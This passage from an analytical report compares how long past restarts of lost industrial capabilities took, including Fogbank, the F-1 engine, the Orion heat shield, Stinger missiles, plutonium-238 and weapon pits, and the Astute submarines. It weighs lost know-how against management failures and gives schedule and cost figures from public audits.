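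The impurity also differed from the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, because the Fogbank workers could not have taught a beginner about it, even by working side by side. Experienced staff might still have shortened the search, because, according to the Los Alamos article, the original scientists had seen similar production failures. Someone who remembered those failures, or knew how the old inputs had differed, could have suggested where to look.

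A plant that had never closed would also have traced the problem more easily. If its staff had changed the cleaning method and the next batches had failed, they would have suspected that change. In 2007 the building, most of the staff and the inputs had changed since the last good production, so the engineers had many more possible causes to rule out.

This affects which precautions are worth paying for. *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes how Los Alamos now records technical interviews with its staff on video. Interviews can preserve some tacit knowledge, but they would not have revealed the impurity. Stored samples of the old inputs and finished product would have been more useful, since later engineers could have compared them with their own. Routine production data can also help, because it may include measurements whose importance nobody recognised at the time. Los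 Alamos National Laboratory (2026) gives the production records of Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant, as an example of old data that still supports new work.

The recovery also taught the engineers something the original makers had not known. NNSA said the new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than" the old. Outsiders cannot check this, or find out how much of the trouble the impurity caused, because the evidence is classified. GAO's public report does not mention an impurity.

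### Lost knowledge or bad management

GAO wrote that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material" because records were sparse and staff had left. NNSA rejected this in a list of questions and answers in August 2009, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, saying it had neither lost the recipe nor forgotten how to make Fogbank. The government had closed and dismantled the plant in the early 1990s, before anyone planned to refurbish the W76, so NNSA had to recreate the capability from scratch. NNSA attributed its difficulties to the problems that come with any new and technically complex process, but conceded that retirements had made the task harder.

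The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since both accept that the plant was gone and that most of the experienced people had left. The agency may be right, in a narrow sense, that it still had the recipe, because nobody had known about the impurity and so nobody could have forgotten it. But in 2007 that recipe did not reliably produce usable Fogbank, which matters more to anyone planning a restart than whether the knowledge counts as lost. One of the agency's own laboratories did use the word "lost" in the title of its article.

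GAO mainly criticised NNSA's management, saying that NNSA might have avoided or reduced the delay and extra cost if it had carried out its own three precautions. In reply, NNSA accepted that its funding choices had kept it from fully carrying out one weapon's risk plan. The B61 programme supports the criticism, because NNSA made similar mistakes there. It fixed delivery dates before it knew whether it could reuse a plastic from the old bombs. Tests seemed to rule that out, so it spent $11 million on a substitute it failed to make. NNSA met its schedule only because the military relaxed a requirement, it recovered enough of the old plastic from dismantled bombs, and the government cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

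The argument had political stakes because the government had been considering a newly designed warhead to replace the old ones. Supporters could cite Fogbank as evidence that the country was losing the ability to maintain its existing weapons. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times that "we forgot how to make fogbank". Arms-control groups had reason to prefer the other explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) blamed poor planning and incompetent management at least as much as a shortage of trained staff or modern facilities. Nuclear Watch New Mexico took the eventual success as proof that the existing programmes were enough.

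The dates give a better basis for judging between them. GAO says only that the plant opened about a year late, so the middle date in this breakdown is approximate:

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to March 2005 | About 5 years | Pilot trials, and the time planned for designing and building the plant |
| March 2005 to spring 2006 | About 1 year | Late construction, slow preparation and the safety dispute |
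| Spring 2006 to spring 2008 | About 2 years | Production trials, faulty batches and the search for the cause |

The agency's explanation, that it had to rebuild a closed capability, accounts for most of the first five years. But those years are a poor measure of how fast anyone could have built the plant, because NNSA did not need the first warhead until September 2007 and chose the opening date to leave two years for trials. With an earlier deadline and more money, it might have opened the plant sooner.

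Bad management accounts for the next year, and probably for the whole overrun. GAO noted that the plant and the first warhead were each about a year late. Production also succeeded roughly two years after the plant opened, which is how long NNSA had allowed for relearning. If the plant had opened on time and the work had gone at the same pace, good Fogbank would have been ready in spring 2007, in time for a September warhead. This calculation is rough, because the engineers were helped by a crash programme that NNSA might not have launched without a deadline so close.

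Missing knowledge explains only part of the last two years, because any new plant needs some trial production, even with experienced staff and complete instructions. The clearest delay it caused was the year or so between the discovery of the faulty batches and the first successful production. Some of the earlier trials probably went on relearning too, so a reasonable estimate is that missing knowledge accounts for one to two of the eight years. The pilot trials add little to that estimate because they ran while NNSA was waiting for the plant. A quicker diagnosis, with or without AI, could have saved some of that time, but the plant would still have opened a year late.

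## The Saturn V's F-1 engine, and other restarts that lacked parts and suppliers

The Saturn V, the rocket that carried American astronauts to the Moon, flew 13 times between 1967 and 1973. Many of its documents survive, despite a popular story that NASA, the American space agency, could not build another because it lost or destroyed the plans. NASA said in 2000 that it kept the blueprints on microfilm at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, according to Moon Hoax Debunked's *How is it possible that the Saturn V blueprints have been lost?* (2017). The federal archives near Atlanta store about 82 cubic metres of Saturn papers.

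Engineers still could not have built the rocket from those papers alone. Some of the knowledge they needed had never been written down, as with Fogbank, and they would also have needed tools that the contractors had scrapped and parts that nobody made any more.

### What the documents left out

*Thunder in a bottle*, an article published in The Space Review in about 2006, draws on its author's search of the archives near Atlanta and at several NASA centres. The archives held hundreds of thousands of pages, but with considerable gaps and nothing close to a complete set of plans. NASA had never owned a complete set because it bought the rocket from many contractors, who kept the detailed manufacturing documents at their own plants and could throw them away afterwards unless the contract forbade it. The firms that built the first and second stages did not share their documents with each other.

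By the mid-1970s the contractors' tooling was all gone, including the jigs that held parts in position during assembly, which were big enough for fuel tanks ten metres across. Anyone with a perfect set of rocket drawings would have had to redesign the tools before building the rocket. Paul Shawcross, of NASA's Office of Inspector General, thought the parts were the real obstacle. In a comment quoted in the online discussion *Why are there no Saturn 5 rocket plans?* (2008), he pointed to "hundreds of thousands of parts that are simply not manufactured any more".

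Rocketdyne built the five F-1 engines in the first stage, and its workers finished them largely by hand. Each engine had thousands of welds, and small differences between engines went unrecorded. Workers also drilled hundreds of holes in the injector, the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the combustion chamber. On one surviving engine, a worker began drilling a hole in the wrong place, stopped, and drilled it in the right place, and Rocketdyne kept the plate. An inspector who had only the drawing could tell that the first attempt was misplaced, but not whether the mistake was harmless.

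The drawings also left out the reasons for some features. Early F-1 engines tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant began to oscillate violently. Engineers fixed this by trial and error, adding metal baffles to the injector, but never found out whether their arrangement was the best one. A later engineer could copy the baffles exactly but would have little guidance on which changes were safe.

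Rocketdyne took unusual care to preserve what it knew about the F-1. At the end of the Apollo programme it compiled twenty volumes on how to produce the engine. It also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built it, asking which parts had been difficult and what tricks they had learned. Several complete engines stayed in storage.

In 1992 the company used this material and its remaining staff to estimate the cost of restarting production of the F-1A, a more powerful version that it had tested but never flown. It found 248 people with F-1 experience who were still working and another 76 who had retired but were available. Reopening the line would have cost $315 million in 1991 dollars, about 18 per cent of the original development cost. That included $100 million for four test engines and a spare, but apparently not the work needed on the old test stands. Each engine would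 then have cost about $15 million if NASA ordered at least 40. Spreading the restart cost over 40 engines would have raised the cost of each to about $23 million.

Rocketdyne had some reason to be confident in its estimate. It told NASA that in 1989 it had restarted production of the Delta rocket's engines after a 21-year gap. But NASA never ordered the F-1A, so nobody tested the estimate, and it became less reliable every year as the experienced staff retired.

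### The engine in the workshop

Twenty years later NASA was developing the Space Launch System, a rocket on the scale of the Saturn V, and was considering kerosene engines for its boosters. The younger engineers at Marshall knew hydrogen engines but had little experience with large kerosene ones. In 2012 a small team got permission to take apart a stored F-1, which Rocketdyne had assembled in 1968, to see how it worked.

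The special tools for opening the engine had disappeared, so the team designed new ones from a structured-light scan of the engine's exterior. In this method, a projector casts stripes on an object and cameras record how the surface distorts them. One bolt needed its own adaptor, which the team 3D-printed in metal in less than half a day. The team then scanned the individual parts and built a detailed computer model of the engine.

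They also decided to fire one component, the gas generator. This small burner drives the turbine for the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps. The team took one from an engine at Marshall and another, in almost perfect condition, from an engine owned by the Smithsonian museum in Washington. According to Space War's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), they cleaned the old parts and printed some new ones for the test. The rubber and plastic seals had hardened or rotted, and because the available plastics had changed since the 1960s, the team needed a lot of chemistry to make working replacements.

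On 10 January 2013 the generator ran for 20 seconds (Pearlman, 2013, *Blast from the Past*). This was one in a series of about ten firings. The engineers took measurements that their predecessors could not, and NASA could share them freely because it had done the work itself.

The tests showed that a new team could recover the engine's geometry without the original tools, and that a well-kept part still worked after more than forty years. They were much weaker evidence that anyone could manufacture an F-1. The generator's main components dated from the 1960s, and it produced about 31,000 pounds of thrust, roughly 2 per cent of the whole engine's. The team did not fire the main combustion chamber, where the oscillations had destroyed engines. A full firing at Marshall would have been impractical because NASA had converted the old test facilities to other uses, and Huntsville had grown so much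 that the noise might have broken windows across the city.

### Why the F-1B was a new design

In October 2012 NASA awarded a 30-month, $73.3 million contract to a team led by Dynetics, an engineering company in Huntsville, with Rocketdyne as a partner. The team was to study boosters for the Space Launch System, each with two F-1B engines. According to The Space Review's *A mighty thunderous silence*, the F-1B design kept the proven elements of the F-1 and the improvements of the F-1A, but Dynetics wanted a cheaper engine and saw no reason to reproduce 1960s workmanship.

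The designers replaced many small welded pieces with a few large ones, which cut one major section from 5,600 parts to 40 and removed the need for hand welding. They dropped two of the most expensive components, the exhaust manifold and the nozzle extension. Computers would control most of the new engine's start sequence, which in the old engine had relied on a chain of mechanical triggers.

With these changes, Rocketdyne would not have had to train people in a style of welding no longer practiced or find thousands of obsolete parts, as it would have to copy the original engine. But it would have had to show that the new combustion chamber and nozzle worked, because the 2,771 firings of the original engines were only partial evidence that a different design would work.

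NASA then stopped studying upgrades to the rocket, and the F-1 work ended. NASA never ordered a restart and Rocketdyne never delivered a new engine, so we can't use the F-1 to measure how long recovery takes, although people often cite it as a lost technology. Production has not resumed in the decades since 1973, mostly for lack of demand.

NASA did restart production of another engine, the RS-25, which had powered the space shuttle. In about 2006 The Space Review doubted that reopening the production line would cost much, because staff who refurbished used engines needed many of the same skills and facilities. NASA awarded the restart contract in 2015, and L3Harris (2025), which now owns the engine business, announced in June 2025 that a new engine had passed its acceptance test. The recovery therefore took about ten years, even with an experienced maker. It probably could have gone faster,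 because the contract also covered new manufacturing methods and redesigned components, and NASA had leftover shuttle engines for its first flights.

### Avcoat, an old material in a new form

Avcoat is a heat-shield material that chars and burns away as a spacecraft enters the atmosphere, carrying heat off with it. It protected the Apollo capsules, and NASA later used it on parts of the space shuttle for its earliest flights. When NASA began work on Orion, its new capsule for journeys to the Moon, the original manufacturer, Textron, was still in business.

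NASA engineers spent more than three years comparing eight possible materials, and Textron put Avcoat back into production so they could test it. NASA chose Avcoat in 2009. Technicians built the first Orion shield much as their predecessors had built Apollo's, by filling 330,000 honeycomb cells with Avcoat one at a time. They X-rayed each cell and machined the material to shape. The shield flew in December 2014 on an uncrewed test flight that returned from Earth orbit at up to 20,000 miles per hour.

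Remaking the material was evidently manageable, since Textron had done it before the comparison ended. The first flight came about five years after NASA's choice, but that includes the wait for the rest of the spacecraft.

Filling the cells was slow, so Lockheed Martin, the capsule's main contractor, changed the construction. According to the company's account, quoted by the journalist Leonard David, workers machined fewer than 200 solid blocks of Avcoat in advance and glued them to the shield. Applying the blocks took a quarter of the time. The chemistry was still broadly that of the 1960s, but the shield was a different product and needed its own qualification.

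Much of that testing took place in arc jets, facilities that blow extremely hot, fast gas over a sample. Engineers had run more than 1,000 such tests over 15 years by the time Orion flew to the Moon and back without a crew on Artemis I in late 2022, according to NASA's *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion’s Heat Shield Ready*. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), by NASA's Office of Inspector General, reports that the shield still lost charred material in more than 100 places. Some of the holes were more than an inch deep. The cabin stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe.

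In December 2024 NASA published the cause. Orion had dipped into the upper atmosphere, skipped back out and entered again, a manoeuvre that gives the crew a wider choice of landing sites. Between the two dips the outside of the shield heated more gently, so char formed slowly, but heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas. Gas could not pass through most of the Avcoat, so pressure built up until the outer layer cracked and pieces broke away.

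The ground tests had not revealed this because they used higher heating rates than the capsule experienced in flight. At those rates, a porous char forms quickly and lets the gas escape. Investigators cut about 200 samples from the shield, ran 121 more tests and improved an arc jet until they could reproduce the cracking.

A few areas of the shield had been permeable from the start, and those areas did not crack. Engineers had noticed them before the flight but had not understood their importance. The Space Review quotes Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, as saying afterwards that permeability "is essential". As with the impurity in Fogbank, whether the product worked depended on a property that few people had worried about.

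It is less clear that anyone had forgotten anything. Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer interviewed for Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, blamed the change from honeycomb to blocks. NASA's explanation is based on permeability and the heating during the skip. Both could be right, but neither implies that the Apollo engineers knew something their successors didn't. The stronger lesson is about testing, because the material's good record applied to a particular construction and way of flying, and even a thousand tests did not cover the new combination.

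By the time NASA understood the problem, it had already built the shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew. It kept that shield and planned a steeper return so that the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. Some former astronauts objected. Pope thought the mission would probably succeed but put the risk of the shield failing between one in fifty and one in five. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who had taken part in NASA's review, considered the risk acceptable.

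Artemis II returned safely on 10 April 2026. Inspectors found about nine places where char had broken off, according to *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), a report on a meeting of NASA's safety panel. One safe return doesn't show how large the risk was, since a mission with a one-in-five chance of failure would still probably succeed. The drop from more than 100 places to about nine is better evidence that NASA had found the right cause, particularly as NASA (2026) reported that the damage matched what it expected from its improved ground tests.

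The steeper path cuts the distance Orion can travel after entering the atmosphere by more than half, which makes it harder to avoid bad weather at the landing site. From Artemis III onwards, NASA is changing the material instead, and has been making more permeable blocks in New Orleans. That mission, planned for 2027, will stay in Earth orbit, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, so the new blocks will probably not face a return from the Moon before 2028, nearly twenty years after NASA chose Avcoat.

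### The Stinger and its missing electronics

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent more than 1,400 from its own stocks in about two months. It had not bought any for about 18 years.

Greg Hayes, the head of Raytheon, which makes the Stinger, told investors in April 2022 that some components were no longer sold and that the company would have to redesign electronics in the seeker, the front section that finds and follows the target. Breaking Defense's *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine* (2022) adds that the production line had never fully closed. Raytheon was still making small numbers for a foreign customer, which supplied many of the obsolete parts itself. This kept some skills and equipment in use, but too few of the old parts were left to fill a large American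 order.

In May 2022 the US Army ordered 1,700 Stinger missiles. According to Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023), Raytheon brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile, and pulled old test equipment out of warehouses. Its engineers redesigned circuit cards and other components. Workers still had to do much of the assembly by hand, including fitting the nose cone, because automating it would have required redesigning the whole seeker and a long certification process.

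The expected dates moved quickly:

| When announced | Who | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Greg Hayes, Raytheon | Output high enough to rebuild the stockpile in 2023 or 2024 |
| May 2022 | The Pentagon | No deliveries from the new order until 2026 |
| June 2023 | Wes Kremer, Raytheon | About 30 months before missiles start leaving the line |

It is unclear when Kremer's thirty months began. They would end in late 2024 if counted from the order, or in December 2025 if counted from the interview. Kremer mainly blamed the time needed to set up the factory and train people, while Hayes stressed the redesign. The two can happen at the same time, so we can't tell from the public statements which one determined how long the work took.

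The Pentagon's date implies a recovery time of about four years, though this is a planned figure rather than a measured one. Even as a plan, it is strikingly long, because Raytheon was better placed than most firms that restart a product. It had a small working line, some of the original staff, a customer with money, and a war that gave the order priority.

### How one missing part spreads

Engineers rarely draw everything that goes into a product. A drawing of a circuit card often lists a chip by its catalogue number, and a drawing of a valve may specify a named grade of rubber. Engineers save work by leaving these to suppliers, who have their own drawings, machines and suppliers. Once those suppliers are gone, an organisation can have all of its own drawings and still not know how to make the chip.

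Large products are especially vulnerable to parts going off sale because they contain so many different ones. Suppose that after a long break each purchased part has a 99.9 per cent chance of still being on sale, independently of the others.

| Different purchased parts | Parts missing on average | Chance that none is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

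Parts often disappear in groups, for instance when a supplier closes, so the actual odds would differ. But a manufacturer restarting a complicated product may still have to replace several parts even if almost all of its supply chain is intact.

Replacing one of them can add months of design and qualification, even if the part costs only a few dollars. If a missile's circuit card needs a chip that nobody makes anymore, an engineer might pick a modern chip that runs at a lower voltage, so the card needs a converter. The converter gives off heat, so the engineer has to move a sensitive component away from it. Because the layout has changed, the card must pass its vibration and temperature tests again. The customer may then want to test the seeker with the new card inside, and perhaps fire a few complete missiles.

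A stockpile of critical parts, one of the measures in a smart shutdown, can postpone this. The Stinger's foreign customer was in effect drawing on such a stockpile. But a sudden jump in demand, a common reason for restarting production of an old weapon, also uses up the stockpile sooner.

Having to repeat tests also affects how much engineers change. Raytheon changed only what it had to, because a wider redesign would have required a long certification during a war. The F-1B's designers had no urgent order to fill and would have had to test a new engine anyway, so it made sense to change a lot at once and remove thousands of parts that someone would otherwise have had to make. The Orion heat shield shows the risk of making large changes. Blocks were faster to make than honeycomb, but the first full test of the new construction was a flight back from the Moon, and fixing the problems it revealed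 has taken NASA several more years.

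## Rebuilding plants, licences and workforces

A few specialists with borrowed equipment can often make one good example of a lost product. Full-rate production usually requires a dedicated plant, permission to run it and enough trained people for every shift, and an organisation may need another decade to assemble them. Three government programmes show how long the delay between the first good example and full-rate production can be: the American programmes to make plutonium-238 for spacecraft and plutonium cores for warheads, and Britain's Astute submarine programme.

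### Fifty grams of plutonium-238

Spacecraft that cannot rely on solar panels get electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium-238. The United States stopped making plutonium-238 in 1988, then used its stockpile and bought more from Russia until 2009, according to Thomas (2017), in *Plutonium Supply for Robotic NASA Missions Probed by Science Committee, GAO*. The Department of Energy began restarting production in 2011, and NASA paid for it.

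In December 2015 the department announced that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had made 50 grams of plutonium-238 (Ambrose 2016, *Oak Ridge scientists produce first plutonium-238 in 28 years*). This was a demonstration batch, so the first accepted unit came somewhat later. In 2017 an official told Congress that newly made fuel would go into the Mars rover due for launch in 2020.

The goal was 1.5 kilograms a year, thirty times the first batch. A rover's generator needs about 4 kilograms, eighty times the first batch, so fuelling one would take 32 months even at the full rate. The department planned to reach 0.4 kilograms a year by 2019 and the full rate by the mid-2020s. By autumn 2017, nearly two years after the announcement, Oak Ridge had made 100 grams in total. GAO's *Space Exploration* (2017) gives 2026 as the target date for the full rate, fifteen years after the restart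 began and more than ten after the first batch.

GAO doubted the target for reasons that all concerned scale. Officials said they had not yet perfected the chemical processing enough to meet the production goal. They needed two reactors but had qualified only one, and the other still had to undergo scheduled maintenance. The department also had to hire and train more staff. Despite these problems, a small team with one reactor had made 50 grams.

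Funding problems added to the delay, though it is hard to say by how much. Shelby Oakley of GAO told Congress that uncertain funding had led the department to manage the restart in short, separate pieces, which made its cost and completion date hard to predict. The estimated cost had risen from $85–125 million to about $235 million. A department official said that a larger 2017 budget would reduce risk and speed up the work. At the time, the department gave 2025 as the date for full-rate production, a year earlier than GAO's date.

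More money could not have removed every limit. For the 2016 budget year, a committee of the House of Representatives wanted to put $20 million towards making 1.5 to 5 kilograms a year, starting that year. Congress cut the sum to $15 million but kept the target. Oak Ridge was then making tens of grams.

In July 2023, almost eight years after the first batch, the department announced that Oak Ridge had shipped half a kilogram to Los Alamos. This was Oak Ridge's largest delivery since the restart and equalled a third of the planned annual output. The department still expected to reach the full rate in 2026.

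### Two first pits at Los Alamos

A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear warhead. The United States made pits in large numbers at Rocky Flats in Colorado until 1989, when the plant closed after an FBI raid. In 1996 the Department of Energy chose Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico as the interim replacement. It expected the laboratory to produce 50 or 100 pits a year by 2003, at a capital cost of $310 million or $354 million.

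Those figures come from Los Alamos Study Group's *DOE/NNSA War Reserve (WR) pit production commitments and results at LANL*. The group campaigns against pit production, but it cites an official document for nearly every promise it lists. By 1998 the department had learned that the earthquake hazard at Los Alamos was greater than it had thought, and had changed its building plans. The department now expected only 20 pits a year by 2007.

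Los Alamos produced its first accepted pits in 2007, about eleven years after the department chose the site. It made 11 that year, then 6, 4, 6, 2 and 1. The Study Group counts 30 from 2007 to 2012, while Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, counts 31 from 2007 to 2011. All were for one type of warhead, the W88, and the falling numbers may reflect how few pits the W88 needed rather than trouble in the plant. Either way, Los Alamos showed that it could make acceptable pits, but its output did not come near the planned rate.

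Los Alamos then lost much of the capability again. In 2011 staff mishandled plutonium rods while arranging them for a photograph, a serious breach of the rules that prevent an accidental chain reaction. Specialists in preventing such accidents resigned. NNSA stopped most of the plutonium work in 2013, and the facility did not fully resume work for nearly four years. The laboratory had the building and six years of production experience, but it could not operate without a small group of safety staff.

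In October 2024, NNSA accepted the first pit for a newer warhead, the W87-1, seventeen years after the previous first unit.

| Target | Year of promise | Promised for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 100 pits a year at Los Alamos | 1996 | 2003 | No accepted pits until 2007 |
| 20 a year at Los Alamos | 1998 | 2007 | 11 in 2007, then fewer |
| First accepted pit | 2000 | 2001 | 2007 |
| 80 a year at Los Alamos | 2010 | 2022 | None in 2022 |
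| 30 a year at Los Alamos | 2013 | 2021 | Now planned for December 2028 |
| First W87-1 pit | 2022 | 2023 | October 2024 |

Even the current target of 30 pits a year has several meanings. NNSA promises a "capability" for 30 by 2028, which requires only the minimum set of equipment. A "base" rate, planned for the end of 2030, means an even chance of making at least 30 in a given year. A "reliable" rate means a 90 per cent chance, and the equipment for it is due at the end of 2032. An official could therefore announce success in 2028, several years before anyone could count on 30 pits a year.

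GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that Los Alamos gave priority to making the first W87-1 pit through late 2024, which also delayed the installation of equipment needed for full-rate production. Slow deliveries of gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, added to the delay.

The laboratory makes pits in a building where contractors are also removing old equipment and installing new. A project to install a new fire alarm there is 17 months behind schedule, partly because pit production needs the same rooms. The contractor also supplied fewer electricians than planned until it improved its training.

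Expansion requires people as well as machines. Los Alamos is building a new security entrance for about 800 additional employees. Even for this simple building, the schedule NNSA approved in January 2025 sets completion two and a half years after the latest date in the first estimate, partly because workers had found asphalt and debris in the soil.

The Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) reports a more recent restart, in which NNSA qualified the Y-12 complex to make another weapons material, but it gives no production rate.

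### The second pit plant

Since 2018 NNSA has planned to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Congress required the capacity to make 80 a year by 2030. GAO reported in January 2023 that officials had admitted in 2022 that they would miss the deadline.

The Savannah River plant will occupy a large building that the government had started for another nuclear project and abandoned. In June 2021 NNSA estimated that the conversion would cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion and finish between October 2031 and September 2035. By February 2026 GAO was reporting a cost of over $22 billion and completion in September 2035. Production of 50 pits a year would start in 2036. Officials warned GAO that the completion date might slip further.

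In October NNSA set a formal budget of $23.5 billion for the SRPPF main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is near the top of the $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs that GAO identified in 2023 for the whole two-site programme.

The main obstacle at Savannah River appears to be turning the technologies into a plant, not recovering forgotten techniques. GAO attributes the delay to that work. In August 2022 outside reviewers judged that all 33 of the plant's critical technologies had reached at least level 7 on the department's nine-level readiness scale, which roughly means that a full-scale prototype has worked in realistic conditions.

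Design has taken the most time so far. In April 2026 NNSA expected to finish it that September, more than five years after choosing the plant. Officials had enlarged the project to leave space for future work and to remove points where one breakdown could stop production. They also struggled to hire qualified design engineers, and the contractor, a consortium led by the engineering company Fluor, missed its targets. The building's design depended on the design of the gloveboxes inside it, so these delays compounded.

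Buying equipment came next. Bids for gloveboxes were about 40 per cent higher than planned, and the contractor was slow to order them. By June 2025 Fluor had issued 243 of 320 glovebox contracts.

Approval takes time even when nobody objects. GAO was told that a project can spend about a year on the final design review and approval of its budget and schedule. To save time, the department let this project seek approval with 60 per cent of the design complete instead of the usual 90. The contractor submitted its proposal on 30 January 2026, and NNSA was still reviewing it in August, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 28*. The approved budget came in October, nearly nine months after the proposal. Much of this time is hard for people at the factory to shorten, as with Fogbank's plant, where a dispute over safety rules delayed the opening.

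Training is the only step that NNSA has tried to move off the critical path. It is converting a warehouse into a training centre with copies of the plant's equipment, so that operators can practise with harmless materials during construction. NNSA has approved full construction. GAO reports that the centre should bring full production forward by several years once the main plant is complete. This implies that, without early training, the plant would take several years after completion to reach full production.

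The centre's estimated cost rose from $370 million to more than $2 billion after NNSA asked for equipment nearly identical to the plant's. In August 2025 the agency relaxed some requirements to bring the cost down.

Political targets have become more ambitious as construction dates have slipped. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reported that in February 2026 David Beck, a senior NNSA official, told Los Alamos to reach 60 pits a year by the end of 2028, with the ability to rise to 100. In April the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told a House subcommittee that the laboratory had "just begun" production. *EnergySec* (Salem, 2026) gives the goals as 100 pits during the current administration and 80 a year by 2030.

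To make 100 pits between that hearing and January 2029, Los Alamos would have to average three a month. In 2007, the best year of its earlier run, it made fewer than one a month. New equipment and round-the-clock work could raise output well above that, so the old figures do not rule out the target. But the production line has only just started, so it is too early to know how often it will fail.

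### Astute and the missing designers

Britain had the same problem with its Astute-class submarines, each of which takes years to build. The shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness had stayed in operation and had recently built the four Vanguard-class submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. But work on the last Vanguard began in 1993, and work on Astute's hull didn't begin until 2001. By then most of the people who knew how to design and build a nuclear submarine had left. Employment at the yard had fallen from roughly 13,000 around 1990 to about 3,000.

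The government had also cut its own technical staff. *Learning from Experience*, RAND's 2011 review of the programme, traces many of Astute's problems to the long gap in design work and to the Ministry of Defence's decision to give industry more responsibility. In March 1997 the ministry awarded the contract for the first three boats to GEC-Marconi, an electronics company that had bought the yard two years earlier and had little experience of running a submarine programme. BAE Systems took over the business in 1999.

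The yard also adopted 3D design software that it had never used for a whole submarine. Learning the software took longer than expected, drawings arrived late, and builders started before designers had finished. Experienced designers might have noticed sooner that the schedule was unrealistic, but the yard had too few of them, and the ministry had too few to check the yard's work.

By 2003 the programme was in such difficulty that the two sides renegotiated. The ministry agreed to pay about £430 million more, and BAE accepted a loss of £250 million. They also brought in Electric Boat, a submarine builder in Connecticut, which sent experienced staff to Barrow and took on some of the detailed design. Britain could buy this help because an ally had kept designing nuclear submarines. An organisation reviving a product that nobody else makes would have no equivalent company to turn to.

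The first boat's schedule can be divided into three stages:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to start of the hull, mostly design | March 1997 to January 2001 | 3 years 10 months |
| Hull to launch, including the late design work and the renegotiation | January 2001 to June 2007 | 6 years 5 months |
| Launch to commissioning, mostly fitting out, testing and repairs | June 2007 to August 2010 | 3 years 2 months |

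The ministry had planned to have the boat in service in June 2005. According to National Audit Office figures from 2009, the programme was 57 months behind schedule and the first three boats were £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over budget. Training time cannot be separated from design time using these dates, because much of the training consisted of designing and building the first boat.

Later boats were also slow, entering service about three years apart on average up to the sixth in September 2025. This was partly because the government slowed construction after a 2010 defence review, so that the yard would not run out of work before the next missile submarine. It paid more per boat to avoid losing the workforce a second time. The intervals are therefore a poor measure of how fast the yard could have built.

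### How much was low priority and bad management?

One objection is that these programmes are weak evidence about industrial know-how, because governments did not want the products urgently and managed the work badly. A competent contractor working for a customer in a hurry might have been much faster.

Low priority explains some of the slow rebuilding. NASA, for example, could wait for full-rate production of plutonium-238. In 2017 it still had 35 kilograms, about half of it good enough for spacecraft. An official testified that the stock would cover NASA's missions until 2025, or until 2030 if mixed with new material.

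New pits were not urgent for most of this period either. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most types would last at least a century, and its latest study found that they are ageing slowly. The oldest in service are about 48 years old. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, oppose the present speed-up but argue that Los Alamos had also neglected production abilities it already had permission to maintain, which supports the view that past effort was weak.

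In April 2001 the director of Los Alamos described restoring pit production as the laboratory's highest priority, but the first pit was not accepted for another six years.

Bad management is a stronger explanation, and it can be tested against the same agency's other projects. Y-12 already processes lithium for weapons, in a building almost 80 years old. NNSA wants to move that work to a new plant, so it is replacing a capability it still has. GAO reports that the plant will probably cost more than $6 billion, up from an estimate of $871 million to $1.5 billion, and be finished about six years late. The explanations include a poor early design and mistaken planning assumptions, but not lost production skill.

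Y-12's project to shrink its high-security area has also overrun its budget by 66 per cent and its schedule by 33 months. Of the 16 large NNSA projects with approved budgets and schedules, ten had overrun by June 2025. Three of the other six were revising their plans, and the remaining three had started too recently to judge. Given this record, NNSA would probably have delivered a pit plant late even if Rocky Flats had closed the year before. SRS Watch's *MOX-Style Disaster Unleashed?* (2026) quotes NNSA as saying that the Savannah River contractor "underperformed in project execution".

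At least some of the delay caused by poor management belongs in the recovery time, because running such a project is itself a skill that people lose without practice. The British ministry had let go many of the engineers who could have challenged Astute's schedule, and NNSA's contractors struggle to hire designers for a kind of plant that the United States has rarely built since the Cold War. When Los Alamos lost its safety specialists, the result was both a management failure and a loss of know-how.

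The rescue of the Astute submarine programme gives a rough idea of how long the work still takes after a customer has dealt with the worst of these problems. From 2003 the programme had more money, a new contract and experienced American help, and workers had already been building the first hull for two years. The Navy did not get that boat until August 2010.

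## Rare-earth processing and the loss of a market

Warhead pits and nuclear submarines have only one customer, a government that will usually keep paying for a late and expensive product. Rare-earth producers sell mainly to private manufacturers, which can buy the same materials from China, often for less. An American company can therefore rebuild its plant, relearn the process and still go bankrupt, as Molycorp did in 2015 after reopening the country's main mine.

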